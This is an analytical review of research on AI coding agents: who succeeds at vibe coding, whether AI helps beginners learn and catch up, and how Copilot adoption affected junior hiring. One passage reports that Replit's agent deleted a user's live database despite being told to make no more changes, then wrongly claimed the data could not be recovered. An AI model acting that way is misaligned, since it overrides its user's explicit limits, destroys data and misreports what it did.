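Expertise meant how well the user seemed to know the task, rated on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to check, and whether it was usually the user or the agent who corrected the other. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

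Anthropic had the model judge whether the user had achieved their goal. Anthropic counted this as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, code changes saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Producing code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Producing code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
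| All kinds, user rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| All kinds, user rated intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

A session could miss the strict standard simply because nothing in the transcript confirmed that the code worked, so the true shares of working code are probably higher than 34% and 29%. Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

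### Knowing the problem and knowing how to code

Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand their problem, not on coding training. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it. By that reasoning, a curtain seller who knows to charge for whole widths of fabric has an advantage over a programmer who has never sold curtains.

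The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a person's occupation doesn't show whether they can code. Scientists are among the largest groups of users outside software, and many write programs for their research. If half of the users in other occupations can code and succeed as often as software workers do, 34% of the time, the other half would have to succeed 24% of the time for the average to be 29%. The gap between people who can code and people who can't would then be ten percentage points, not the five points between software workers and other users.

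The expertise scale doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge either. Anthropic's example of an expert is a user who shows deep knowledge of the existing code and its technical setting. Some of the experts' advantage over novices may therefore come from knowing how to code.

Another problem is that the model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. If a user's request is vague and the agent has to correct the user several times, the session may look like a novice's and also be more likely to fail. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and the user's broad type of occupation, which rules out some other explanations for the gap but not this one.

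People also chose whether to use Claude Code and what to use it for. It began as a tool for the command line, where people type commands instead of clicking, so a lawyer who uses it is probably more comfortable with computers than most lawyers. Lawyers may also bring it easier tasks than programmers do. However, the strict measure may understate how often people outside software succeed. Programmers routinely save their changes in a way the model can detect, whereas an accountant may take the finished script and leave without saying whether it worked.

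Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code after the session. An accountant might confirm in April that a script works, then discover in June that it leaves out refunds. People without coding training are probably less likely to test for such cases, so the gap in success between them and people with training could be wider over time than at the end of a session.

### OpenAI's "non-developers"

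*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of individual "non-developers" using OpenAI's agent, Codex, rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. OpenAI doesn't give the number for August, but other figures allow an estimate. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) puts Codex's users at more than five million a week, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-developers make up about 38% of individual accounts. If all five million users had individual accounts, about 1.9 million would have been non-developers in June, up from only about 14,000 the previous August.

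Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, sorted people by what they most often asked Codex to do, so an accountant who uses it mainly to build software counts as a developer, and a programmer who uses it mainly to write memos counts as a non-developer. The 137-fold rise in non-developers therefore shows that many more people are using a coding agent for things other than coding, but it doesn't measure how many untrained people are making software.

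OpenAI reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work its own business staff did with Codex, measured by the amount of text Codex produced. Code may take more text than a memo does, so coding may have taken up less than a quarter of their time. These employees can use Codex without limit, attend training sessions on it and have some of the world's best engineers as colleagues. Under those conditions, people hired for other jobs do make software, but OpenAI didn't report how well it worked.

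Both companies gain if employers believe that any employee can direct an agent. But Anthropic also found that people who don't understand their task get far less out of its product.

### What experiments have tested

Unlike studies of usage records, experiments can give everyone the same task. For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students in Zurich make small web apps by describing them to an AI model, without seeing the code. The students had to copy one app, add features to another, and make an unfamiliar one that they could only describe feature by feature. One of the researchers graded the apps without knowing who had made them.

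The average score was 45% of the maximum, and the best was 83%. Students who knew more about computing did better. A student who beat about five-sixths of the others on a computing test typically scored about 7 points out of 100 more than an average student. General reasoning ability explained only part of this link. Since nobody could see the code, knowledge of computing must have helped in some way other than reading the code, perhaps by making students better at breaking a problem into parts. Good writers also made better apps, though that link was no longer statistically clear once the researchers allowed for reasoning ability.

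All the students had taken an introductory computing course and had used AI for programming before, so the experiment suggests that more training helps a little but doesn't show how someone with no training would do. The scores were low partly because of the strict time limit, which several students reached when they were close to a solution, and partly because the model dated from May 2025.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people with no professional experience of programming or data science, but they judged an AI's work instead of making something themselves. Ten people in marketing, sales or business development each reviewed eight analyses of sales data for a fictional television company. They saw a plain-English account of what the code did. Virk and Liu warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best reviewers a $6 bonus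 on top of the $8 payment.

In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and half of the reviewers noticed. In another, the AI looked for the best way to raise sales but considered only levels of spending that the company had already tried, and none of the reviewers noticed. Most reviewers also missed that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales ignored the time of year, which people in marketing know to consider.

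Virk and Liu then tried clearer explanations with 18 new reviewers. Eight of the nine people whose explanation set out each step separately spotted the mistake about prices, compared with four of the nine whose explanation also listed alternatives to each step. The alternatives seemed to help on other tasks, but the groups were too small to show why.

The reviewers knew marketing and still missed mistakes about marketing, which counts against the idea that knowing the problem is enough. The AI was Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and current models would make fewer such mistakes. But using a better model doesn't improve people's ability to catch the mistakes that remain, and people may check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

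In a more recent case, Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code in early 2026 to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. With little prompting, it gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper. A graduate student Hall hired to audit the work found that the agent had missed some data and recorded other data incorrectly. Someone who knew less about research would have had no obvious reason to pay for an audit, because the paper looked finished.

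Neither experiment had untrained people build software. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that 78% of the sources it examined on this point present vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers. But the review could not determine how novices' results differ from experts', because the sources identified their audience but did not compare the two groups. It also found too little evidence to determine which tasks vibe coding suits best.

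### Two projects that worked

The most detailed account of success comes from *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), which sets out steps for scientists who don't program but want to run a published AI model on their own data. Three third-year chemistry students and their tutor at Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, none of whom had a background in programming or data science, followed the steps with the help of AI coding assistants.

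They worked with ProSmith, a model that predicts whether an enzyme will act on a given chemical. Within four months they got it running, matched the accuracy its creators reported, and retrained it on new data. Their first working version classified 93% of the test cases correctly.

They needed several attempts. Retraining kept failing on Windows with errors they couldn't trace, so they moved to a rented Linux machine. They then found that the training data didn't include the enzymes they cared about, and later that many of the enzyme-chemical pairs listed as non-reacting were random pairs nobody had tested. They added better data each time. Finally, they suspected that the model had learned from data meant for testing it, which would have made it look more accurate than it was. They reported this to the developer, inspected the code and concluded that the model hadn't learned from the test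 data.

Achterweust and colleagues tested a workflow they had designed themselves and had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the workflow, the AI assistants or the students' own ability contributed. The institution also chose the model and provided powerful computers. The students knew what a correct result should look like because ProSmith's creators had published its accuracy, an advantage that most new software projects lack. And after four months of installing packages, tracing errors and changing code, the students had learned a good deal of what a programmer knows, which partly explains how they were able to produce working software.

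The second project was much smaller. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman who made an app for managing school trips, for herself and her colleagues. Working entirely in Romanian, she wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and had the tool correct its mistakes, some of them significant. Her case shows that one non-programmer could get the app she needed without expert help, after an online course in which she had made more than twenty practice projects. The paper treats this as proof that non-programmers in general can do the same, which one case does not establish.

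### What breaks after the first version

People who write about vibe coding mostly describe it going well. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) classed 64% of 132 descriptions of the experience in practitioners' accounts as instant success, and 11% as sessions where the code broke down or the user gave up. In a later survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals reported abandoning messy or buggy code at similar rates. Both studies rely on self-reports, which leave out faults that people didn't notice.

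In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each make four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and a photo gallery. They then asked for a new feature, a reorganisation and a change to an existing feature, and checked each version by hand against a list of expectations written beforehand.

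The researchers found 23 different faults, with at least one in every app and from every AI system. In most cases the app still ran and looked normal. The scheduler originally had a rule that nobody could speak in two slots. When the researchers asked for a change to allow several speakers in one slot, all three systems also dropped that rule. If the nurse asked for a second charge nurse on busy shifts, the same kind of mistake could let her app assign one person to two wards at once.

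Other faults damaged stored information. All three photo galleries saved each favourite by its position on the page, so different pictures could appear as favourites after a reload. Lovable's scheduler lost the speakers and the whole schedule when the page was reloaded. A user would notice that loss at once, but might not notice the missing rule until two sessions needed the same speaker.

The researchers wrote their requests in advance, whereas a real user who saw a fault could have asked the AI to fix it. They also told the systems not to use frameworks, although frameworks might have prevented some of the errors. But an AI asked to look for faults doesn't find all of them. When Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps, the best model found 26. At that rate, it would have about an even chance of missing at least one fault in an app with five such faults (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

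The researchers' own tool, FlowCheck, caught all 30 planted faults. The user clicks on parts of the app to state what should happen, for example that pressing a button must change the total, and the tool checks the code against that statement. The comparison favoured FlowCheck because the researchers planted only faults it could describe. It could fully check only 11 of the 23 faults that had arisen naturally. Still, it lets someone who can't read code state a rule once and test it after every change.

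An agent with access to live data can do more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was making an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin restored the data, despite messages from the agent that it couldn't be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones. A professional developer would normally have set up that separation at the start, but Replit's users no longer need to know to do this because the app builder does it for them.

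Security is harder for an untrained person to check, because using an app in the normal way doesn't show what an outsider could do with it. For example, if the database behind the nurse's app doesn't check who is sending a request, anyone who knows its address could download her colleagues' phone numbers. *Vibe Coding Gets You Halfway* (Trent, 2026) lists this as a common flaw in vibe-coded apps, along with putting secret keys in code that every visitor's browser downloads.

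Trent also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which code written by AI models contained a known weakness in roughly 40–45% of tasks, with some recent improvement. These weaknesses occur no matter who gives the instructions, but a developer may find them by reading the code, while someone who can't read it has to rely on another tool or person. This may partly explain why vibe-coded changes in the SWE-chat recordings introduced so many more weaknesses than changes people wrote themselves.

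Someone also has to maintain a program for as long as people use it. A payment company may change its service, or a software library may need an urgent security update. Agents can make many of these changes, but as the speaker scheduler shows, each change can break something that used to work. An untrained owner starts with no understanding of the code, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that even computer science students understood their code less well when an agent wrote it, and then found it harder to extend.

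### What an untrained person can make and keep running

Whether an untrained person can build a program without help depends more on whether they would notice a mistake, and how much harm it could do before they did, than on how complicated the program is.

| Kind of software | Getting a first version | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for one person with results that are easy to check, such as a quiz or a file converter | Usually possible | Usually possible, since the owner can have it rebuilt if it breaks |
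| A tool for a small group with little private data, such as a trip planner | Usually possible after some corrections | Possible if someone keeps backups and tests the important rules again after each change |
| A data analysis that guides a decision | Easy to produce | Reliable only if somebody can judge the method |
| A public service with accounts, payments or private records | Often possible | Unsafe unless a ready-made service or a competent person handles security |

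The nurse's app could belong in the second row or the fourth. If it holds only first names and shifts, and she reads each schedule before posting it, she can probably run it herself. Once it connects to the hospital's staff records, a mistake could expose information about hundreds of people, and she has no good way to tell whether that is happening.

These limits are likely to ease. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, and success rates rose for software workers and everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. App builders can also take over some of the work that users don't know they need to do, as Replit did with the separate database.

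Until AI agents take over more of the work, many business owners will need a professional for part of it. A curtain seller can have an agent build an online shop, leave card details to a payment company, and pay a developer for a day to check who can see customers' addresses. In 2012, building the same shop might have been several weeks of work for a developer.

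## Whether AI tools help beginners catch up and learn the trade

The nurse and the curtain seller each want a program, but neither plans to become a developer. A beginner who wants to become one will compete for jobs with experienced developers who have the same AI tools, so her prospects depend partly on whether the tools help beginners more. She also has to learn enough to notice when the AI is wrong, and a tool could help her finish a task without teaching her how to do that.

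### Early trials favoured beginners

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 55.8% less time than those without it. According to Brookings, 95 people took part, the less experienced ones gained more, and Copilot made no clear difference to whether they succeeded. The researchers thought the results showed promise for helping people move into software careers. Most of them worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

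AI can close the gap between beginners and programmers on a small enough task. Brookings describes an experiment by Campero and colleagues in which 50 people with no programming experience wrote HTML for web pages with help from GPT-3. They did as well as programmers, though they couldn't do the task without GPT-3.

Beginners also gained more than experienced developers in experiments inside companies, though by a smaller margin. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true average increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more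 from it. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) gives the gains as 21–40% for juniors and 7–16% for seniors.

Suppose a senior developer finishes ten tasks a week and a junior finishes six. With gains in the middle of those ranges, the senior would finish about 11 and the junior about 8. The junior's output would rise from 60% of the senior's to about 70%, but most of the gap would remain. This comparison doesn't account for the difficulty of the tasks or the time the senior spends reviewing the junior's extra code.

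### Experienced developers slowed down, then probably sped up

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, seemed to suggest that AI might narrow the gap between beginners and experienced developers by slowing the experienced ones down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI (range 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to make them faster.

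The trial included no beginners, so it can't show that beginners were catching up. The slowdown also seems not to have lasted. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 others. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the others. Neither result is statistically clear, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the others.

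METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall time saving of about 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot.

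If experienced developers now gain from AI too, a beginner has to gain even more to catch up.

### On GitHub, the gains went to experienced developers

The largest study finds the opposite of the company experiments. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by AI. They applied it to more than 30 million code changes, or commits, by 160,097 developers on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The share was 37% for people who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced users.

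The researchers then compared each American developer's output between quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. Going from no AI use to 29% came with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole increase. Their commits rose 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically clear gain. (Daniotti and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which used a different sample, put the overall gain at 2.4%.) In the example above, the junior would still finish six tasks while the senior finished 10.6, so the junior's output would fall from 60% of the senior's to about 56%.

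Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. That is plausible, but the study was not an experiment. A developer who suddenly has more time for a project may both use AI more and make more commits. Commits are also a poor measure of quality, and someone new to GitHub may have programmed elsewhere for years. The classifier's errors probably make all the estimated gains too small, so beginners may have gained something the study could not detect.

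### Why the results differ

How much AI tools help depends heavily on the task. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity, with results measured in standard deviations, which show how much people or projects normally differ. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were too small to distinguish from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short, with clear instructions and little existing code to understand. A web server is also a standard exercise, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many examples.

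How much AI helps also depends on how well developers know the code. Those in METR's first trial were working on projects they knew well, so they had little use for an AI that could explain the project. A junior developer in her first month at a company may save hours by asking the same AI where a change belongs. The review *Vibe Coding* concludes that gains are concentrated among inexperienced developers and in new projects.

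The tools also changed between studies. Autocomplete mainly saved typing and looking things up, which beginners do slowly. An agent leaves more of the planning and checking to the user. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents. The nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and didn't always read the code, but they watched what the agent was doing. Two of them stopped it from installing packages they didn't want, but a beginner may not know which packages to refuse.

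Reviews of the research offer slight evidence that beginners gain more from AI tools than experienced developers do. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found five studies in which juniors benefited more, and mixed results for seniors. Maier and colleagues found no statistically clear difference by experience, though they had few studies to compare. Most of this evidence predates the agents that developers use in late 2026, so it is a poor guide to the current gap.

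### A game that students made but didn't fully understand

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested whether AI closes the gap on a task and what people understand afterwards. 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to make a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board and different rules. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

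The agent group finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements. The agent also closed the gap between stronger and weaker students, at least on this task. Within the agent group, students who had done badly on an earlier web-programming quiz made games as good as those of students who had done well, but in the chatbot group the better-prepared students made better games.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look through it. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, so a typical agent user did worse than nearly 80% of the chatbot users. In both groups, better-prepared students also understood more, so the gap between them and less-prepared students remained in their understanding even though it had disappeared from the games.

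Agent users were worse at remembering the names in their code, recognising pieces of it and saying what a function was for. Not knowing what a function does matters more for the job than forgetting a name, which anyone can look up. The groups did about equally well on questions about what would happen if a line changed, possibly because those questions were too easy.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically clear. Their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse, which an employer looking only at the finished games would have missed.

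### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and all of them then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI scored 50% and the group without it 67%. AI saved only about two minutes on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. That time difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library worked. But four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the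 second task in time, while everyone with AI did.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The study is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new tool than about people learning to program. Participants with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, though only four participants had been coding for three years or less.

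Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
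| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything. Using AI did not in itself prevent learning, but these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway.

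### Using AI as a tutor

A larger experiment found that AI helped people learn, though the subject wasn't programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the group was still 3.9 points ahead.

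About 61% of the students with AI used it mainly as a tutor, for example to explain a concept. Another 9% mainly had it write the essay, and the rest did both. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but lost that advantage when everyone wrote another essay without AI a week later. Students who used it as a tutor, or in both ways, still did better on the test than students without AI.

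The instructions may explain part of the difference from the Trio study. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. Their students spent about the same time studying with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. A junior developer with a deadline is more like Shen and Tamkin's participants. The studies also tested different skills. A good explanation can be enough to answer a question about gene editing, but finding errors in code takes practice.

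In programming courses, using AI has an average effect on learning that is close to zero. Maier and colleagues combined ten studies with 1,069 students. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it. When they couldn't, those who had learned with AI did about as well as the others (−0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24). The higher scores with AI therefore didn't mean that students had learned more, but the studies also don't show that AI generally harms learning.

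Teachers can influence how students use AI tools. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in a compulsory introductory programming course, brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. This is encouraging for such a small intervention, but better prompts do not show that the students learned more.

Students in (Im)Paired Programming who put their requests in technical terms, for example by naming the part of the page to change, answered 74% of the questions about their code correctly. Those who copied the instructions into the agent scored 65%, though both groups started with similar knowledge. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reading the agent's code teaches less than writing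 some of it.

Many students knew they understood less with the agent and still preferred it. One asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you". Whether there is still a point depends partly on how good agents become at checking their own work.

### Experiments last hours and careers last years

The Trio study took about an hour, and (Im)Paired Programming took about two. Seven of the ten studies of programming courses lasted less than ten weeks. A developer who scores 17 points lower after an hour with a library might close the gap by using that library every day for a month. But if she hands every new library to an agent, she could finish her second year without learning any of them well.

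None of these experiments tested the judgement that separates senior developers from juniors, such as choosing a design that will still work when a company has ten times as many customers. Developers learn much of this judgement on the job, partly from colleagues. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people who program with AI, most of them software engineers. Respondents reported that when they worked with AI, they talked less with colleagues about technical problems and used a debugger less. Those with at least five years' experience reported larger differences, but 12 of the 14 with less experience had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison.

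The tools in these studies are also out of date. The Trio study used GPT-4o and (Im)Paired Programming used GPT-4.1, both much weaker than the models available in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their assistant did, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask. But better agents can also give better explanations, so they could either help or harm learning for a beginner who asks for explanations.

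A longer experiment would need beginners who agree to work without AI, and they are getting hard to find. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning in the next pilot only reduced that to about 25%. (Im)Paired Programming gave its comparison group a limited chatbot partly for this reason. It may be easier to compare ways of using AI, for example by giving some classes full solutions and others only hints, and then following the students into their first jobs. Students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2025, a few months after OpenAI launched its coding agent, will graduate in 2029.

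## Whether employers that adopt AI hire more or fewer newcomers

In company experiments, AI tools raised the output of junior developers by a larger percentage than that of senior ones. Employers could respond by hiring more juniors, because each one gets more done, or fewer, because a smaller team can do the same work. Several research groups have matched firms' purchases of AI tools with their hiring records. According to the best evidence, large companies hired fewer junior coders. Some small companies that spent heavily on AI hired more juniors, though it isn't clear that AI was the reason.

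### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 companies in the Americas and Europe from January 2021 to June 2025. The average company had about 8,300 employees, 823 of them in technical jobs such as software, data, testing or security engineering. Together the companies employed about 38% of the US programming workforce. All already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. GitHub began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023, and 62% of the companies had bought it by mid-2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the researchers could see in GitHub's records when each company bought its first licence.

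Simply comparing companies that bought Copilot with those that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers were already more than twice as large on average, employed more engineers, and had expanded quickly during the hiring boom of 2021. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot, as the US central bank raised interest rates. It fell furthest at the companies that had been hiring fastest.

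Raymond and Dillon ran the simple comparison anyway to show how it can mislead. Relative to companies that never bought Copilot, the buyers' technical hiring was about 10% lower after ChatGPT's release than before it, but their technical workforce was about 7% larger. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI reduces hiring or that it creates jobs, depending on which measure they used.

For example, suppose a firm starts 2021 with 100 developers, hires 30 that year and loses 10. In 2022 it hires only 12 and loses another 10. If it then buys Copilot and keeps hiring and losing developers at the 2022 rate, it will have hired fewer per year on average, and had a larger staff, after the purchase than before, although Copilot caused neither change.

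### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. They used the timing of firms' contract reviews with GitHub, which took place about once a year at every company in the study. A developer at a large firm usually can't install a new tool without approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and getting all of them to look at one product outside the normal schedule takes time. At a contract review, they were already looking at GitHub's products.

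The researchers took each company's next review date from GitHub's sales records for December 2022, a month before Copilot went on sale to businesses. A company with a review in February 2023 got an early chance to buy it, while a similar company with a review in November had to wait or make a special effort. Both faced the same interest rates in the same months, so if hiring fell at the February company relative to the November one, Copilot was a likely cause.

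The reviews affected when companies adopted Copilot. Before their review, about 4% of the companies without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

The method fails if review dates affected hiring in some other way. Companies with early and late dates had similar hiring, growth and industries. The early ones were somewhat larger, because GitHub's salespeople had once dealt with the biggest customers at the start of the year. However, allowing for different trends by size and industry hardly changed the results. Companies also hired as many accountants as before, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze.

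In another check, the researchers pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, when businesses couldn't yet buy Copilot, and found no clear fall in hiring. This is limited evidence because the check covered only the first two quarters after the pretend review, and the real fall came mostly in the third and fourth.

### From 7.6% to 29%

A year after their review, companies' monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower than it would have been if they had still been waiting for the review. This figure is an average over all companies that reached their review, including about four in five for which the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot by then, because they had bought it anyway or still didn't want it. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline came from the remaining fifth, and the effect on those companies was about five times as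 large.

Raymond and Dillon did this calculation with quarterly figures. Hiring fell by 0.073 log points (the units of the earlier supply and demand model), and adoption rose by 0.215, or 21.5 percentage points. Dividing 0.073 by 0.215 gives a fall in hiring of 0.34 log points, or 29% (1 − e^−0.34). The average company had been making about 55 technical hires a quarter, so one that bought Copilot because of its review would have made about 39. With monthly figures, the fall is 34%.

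| Change a year after the review | All companies reviewed | Companies that bought Copilot because of the review | 95% range for those companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers hired | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Technical workers leaving | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |

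The ranges are wide because dividing by 0.215 magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. The 29% is a best guess, and the data are also compatible with no effect. The monthly figure of 7.6% is more certain, though its range is about 0.4% to 14%.

The study found no sign of layoffs, though it can't rule out some at the companies that adopted Copilot. It also found no detectable change in total technical headcount, but it wasn't precise enough to detect a change as small as the drop in hiring would cause. Hiring 7.6% fewer people means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the average company's technical staff. Companies also advertised fewer technical jobs and didn't clearly take longer to fill them, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

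Across all the companies, average technical hiring fell from 55 to 39 people a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10–51% of that drop to Copilot. The share depends on whether companies that bought Copilot without being prompted by a review cut hiring as much as companies that needed that prompt. The rest of the drop had other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

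### Fewer junior coders, more qualified seniors

To find out which jobs the companies had stopped filling, Raymond and Dillon used a Claude model to estimate how much of each technical job was coding, based on descriptions of jobs that people had started between 2018 and 2022. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 7% for systems engineers and 5% for design engineers. After the reviews, estimated junior hiring fell in all four roles with the most coding and rose in all four with the least. Hiring of experienced workers did not follow this pattern.

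This contrast is stronger evidence than the 40% figure for junior software engineers, because it draws on all eight roles and is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also helps rule out a general cut in technical budgets as the explanation, since that should have reduced junior hiring in systems engineering too. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduced this share to 52%.

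In this study, "junior" workers include interns, trainees and people early in their careers, not only those in their first job. The average junior software engineer started the job 4.8 years after finishing a bachelor's degree. The juniors whom companies still hired were about as educated and experienced as before. The study therefore can't show whether complete beginners fared worse than juniors with a few years' experience.

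The number of experienced software engineers hired didn't clearly change, but the companies became choosier. After a review, the experienced engineers they hired were on average 1.3 years further from their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The companies hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of posts they filled from inside didn't clearly change.

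The direction of these changes is easier to believe than their size. If only a fifth of companies adopted Copilot because of the review, those companies would have had to raise the average experience of these hires by more than six years (1.3 ÷ 0.2) to produce the overall increase. A smaller rise is well within the margin of error.

Raymond and Dillon also looked at India, where more than half of the companies employed technical staff. AI could have made engineers there more attractive by helping them with unfamiliar code and communication, or less attractive if they did well-defined work that AI can take over. They found no sign that hiring moved to India, and if anything it slowed more there than at home. But the estimate for India could be wrong by more than 30% in either direction, so a substantial shift remains possible.

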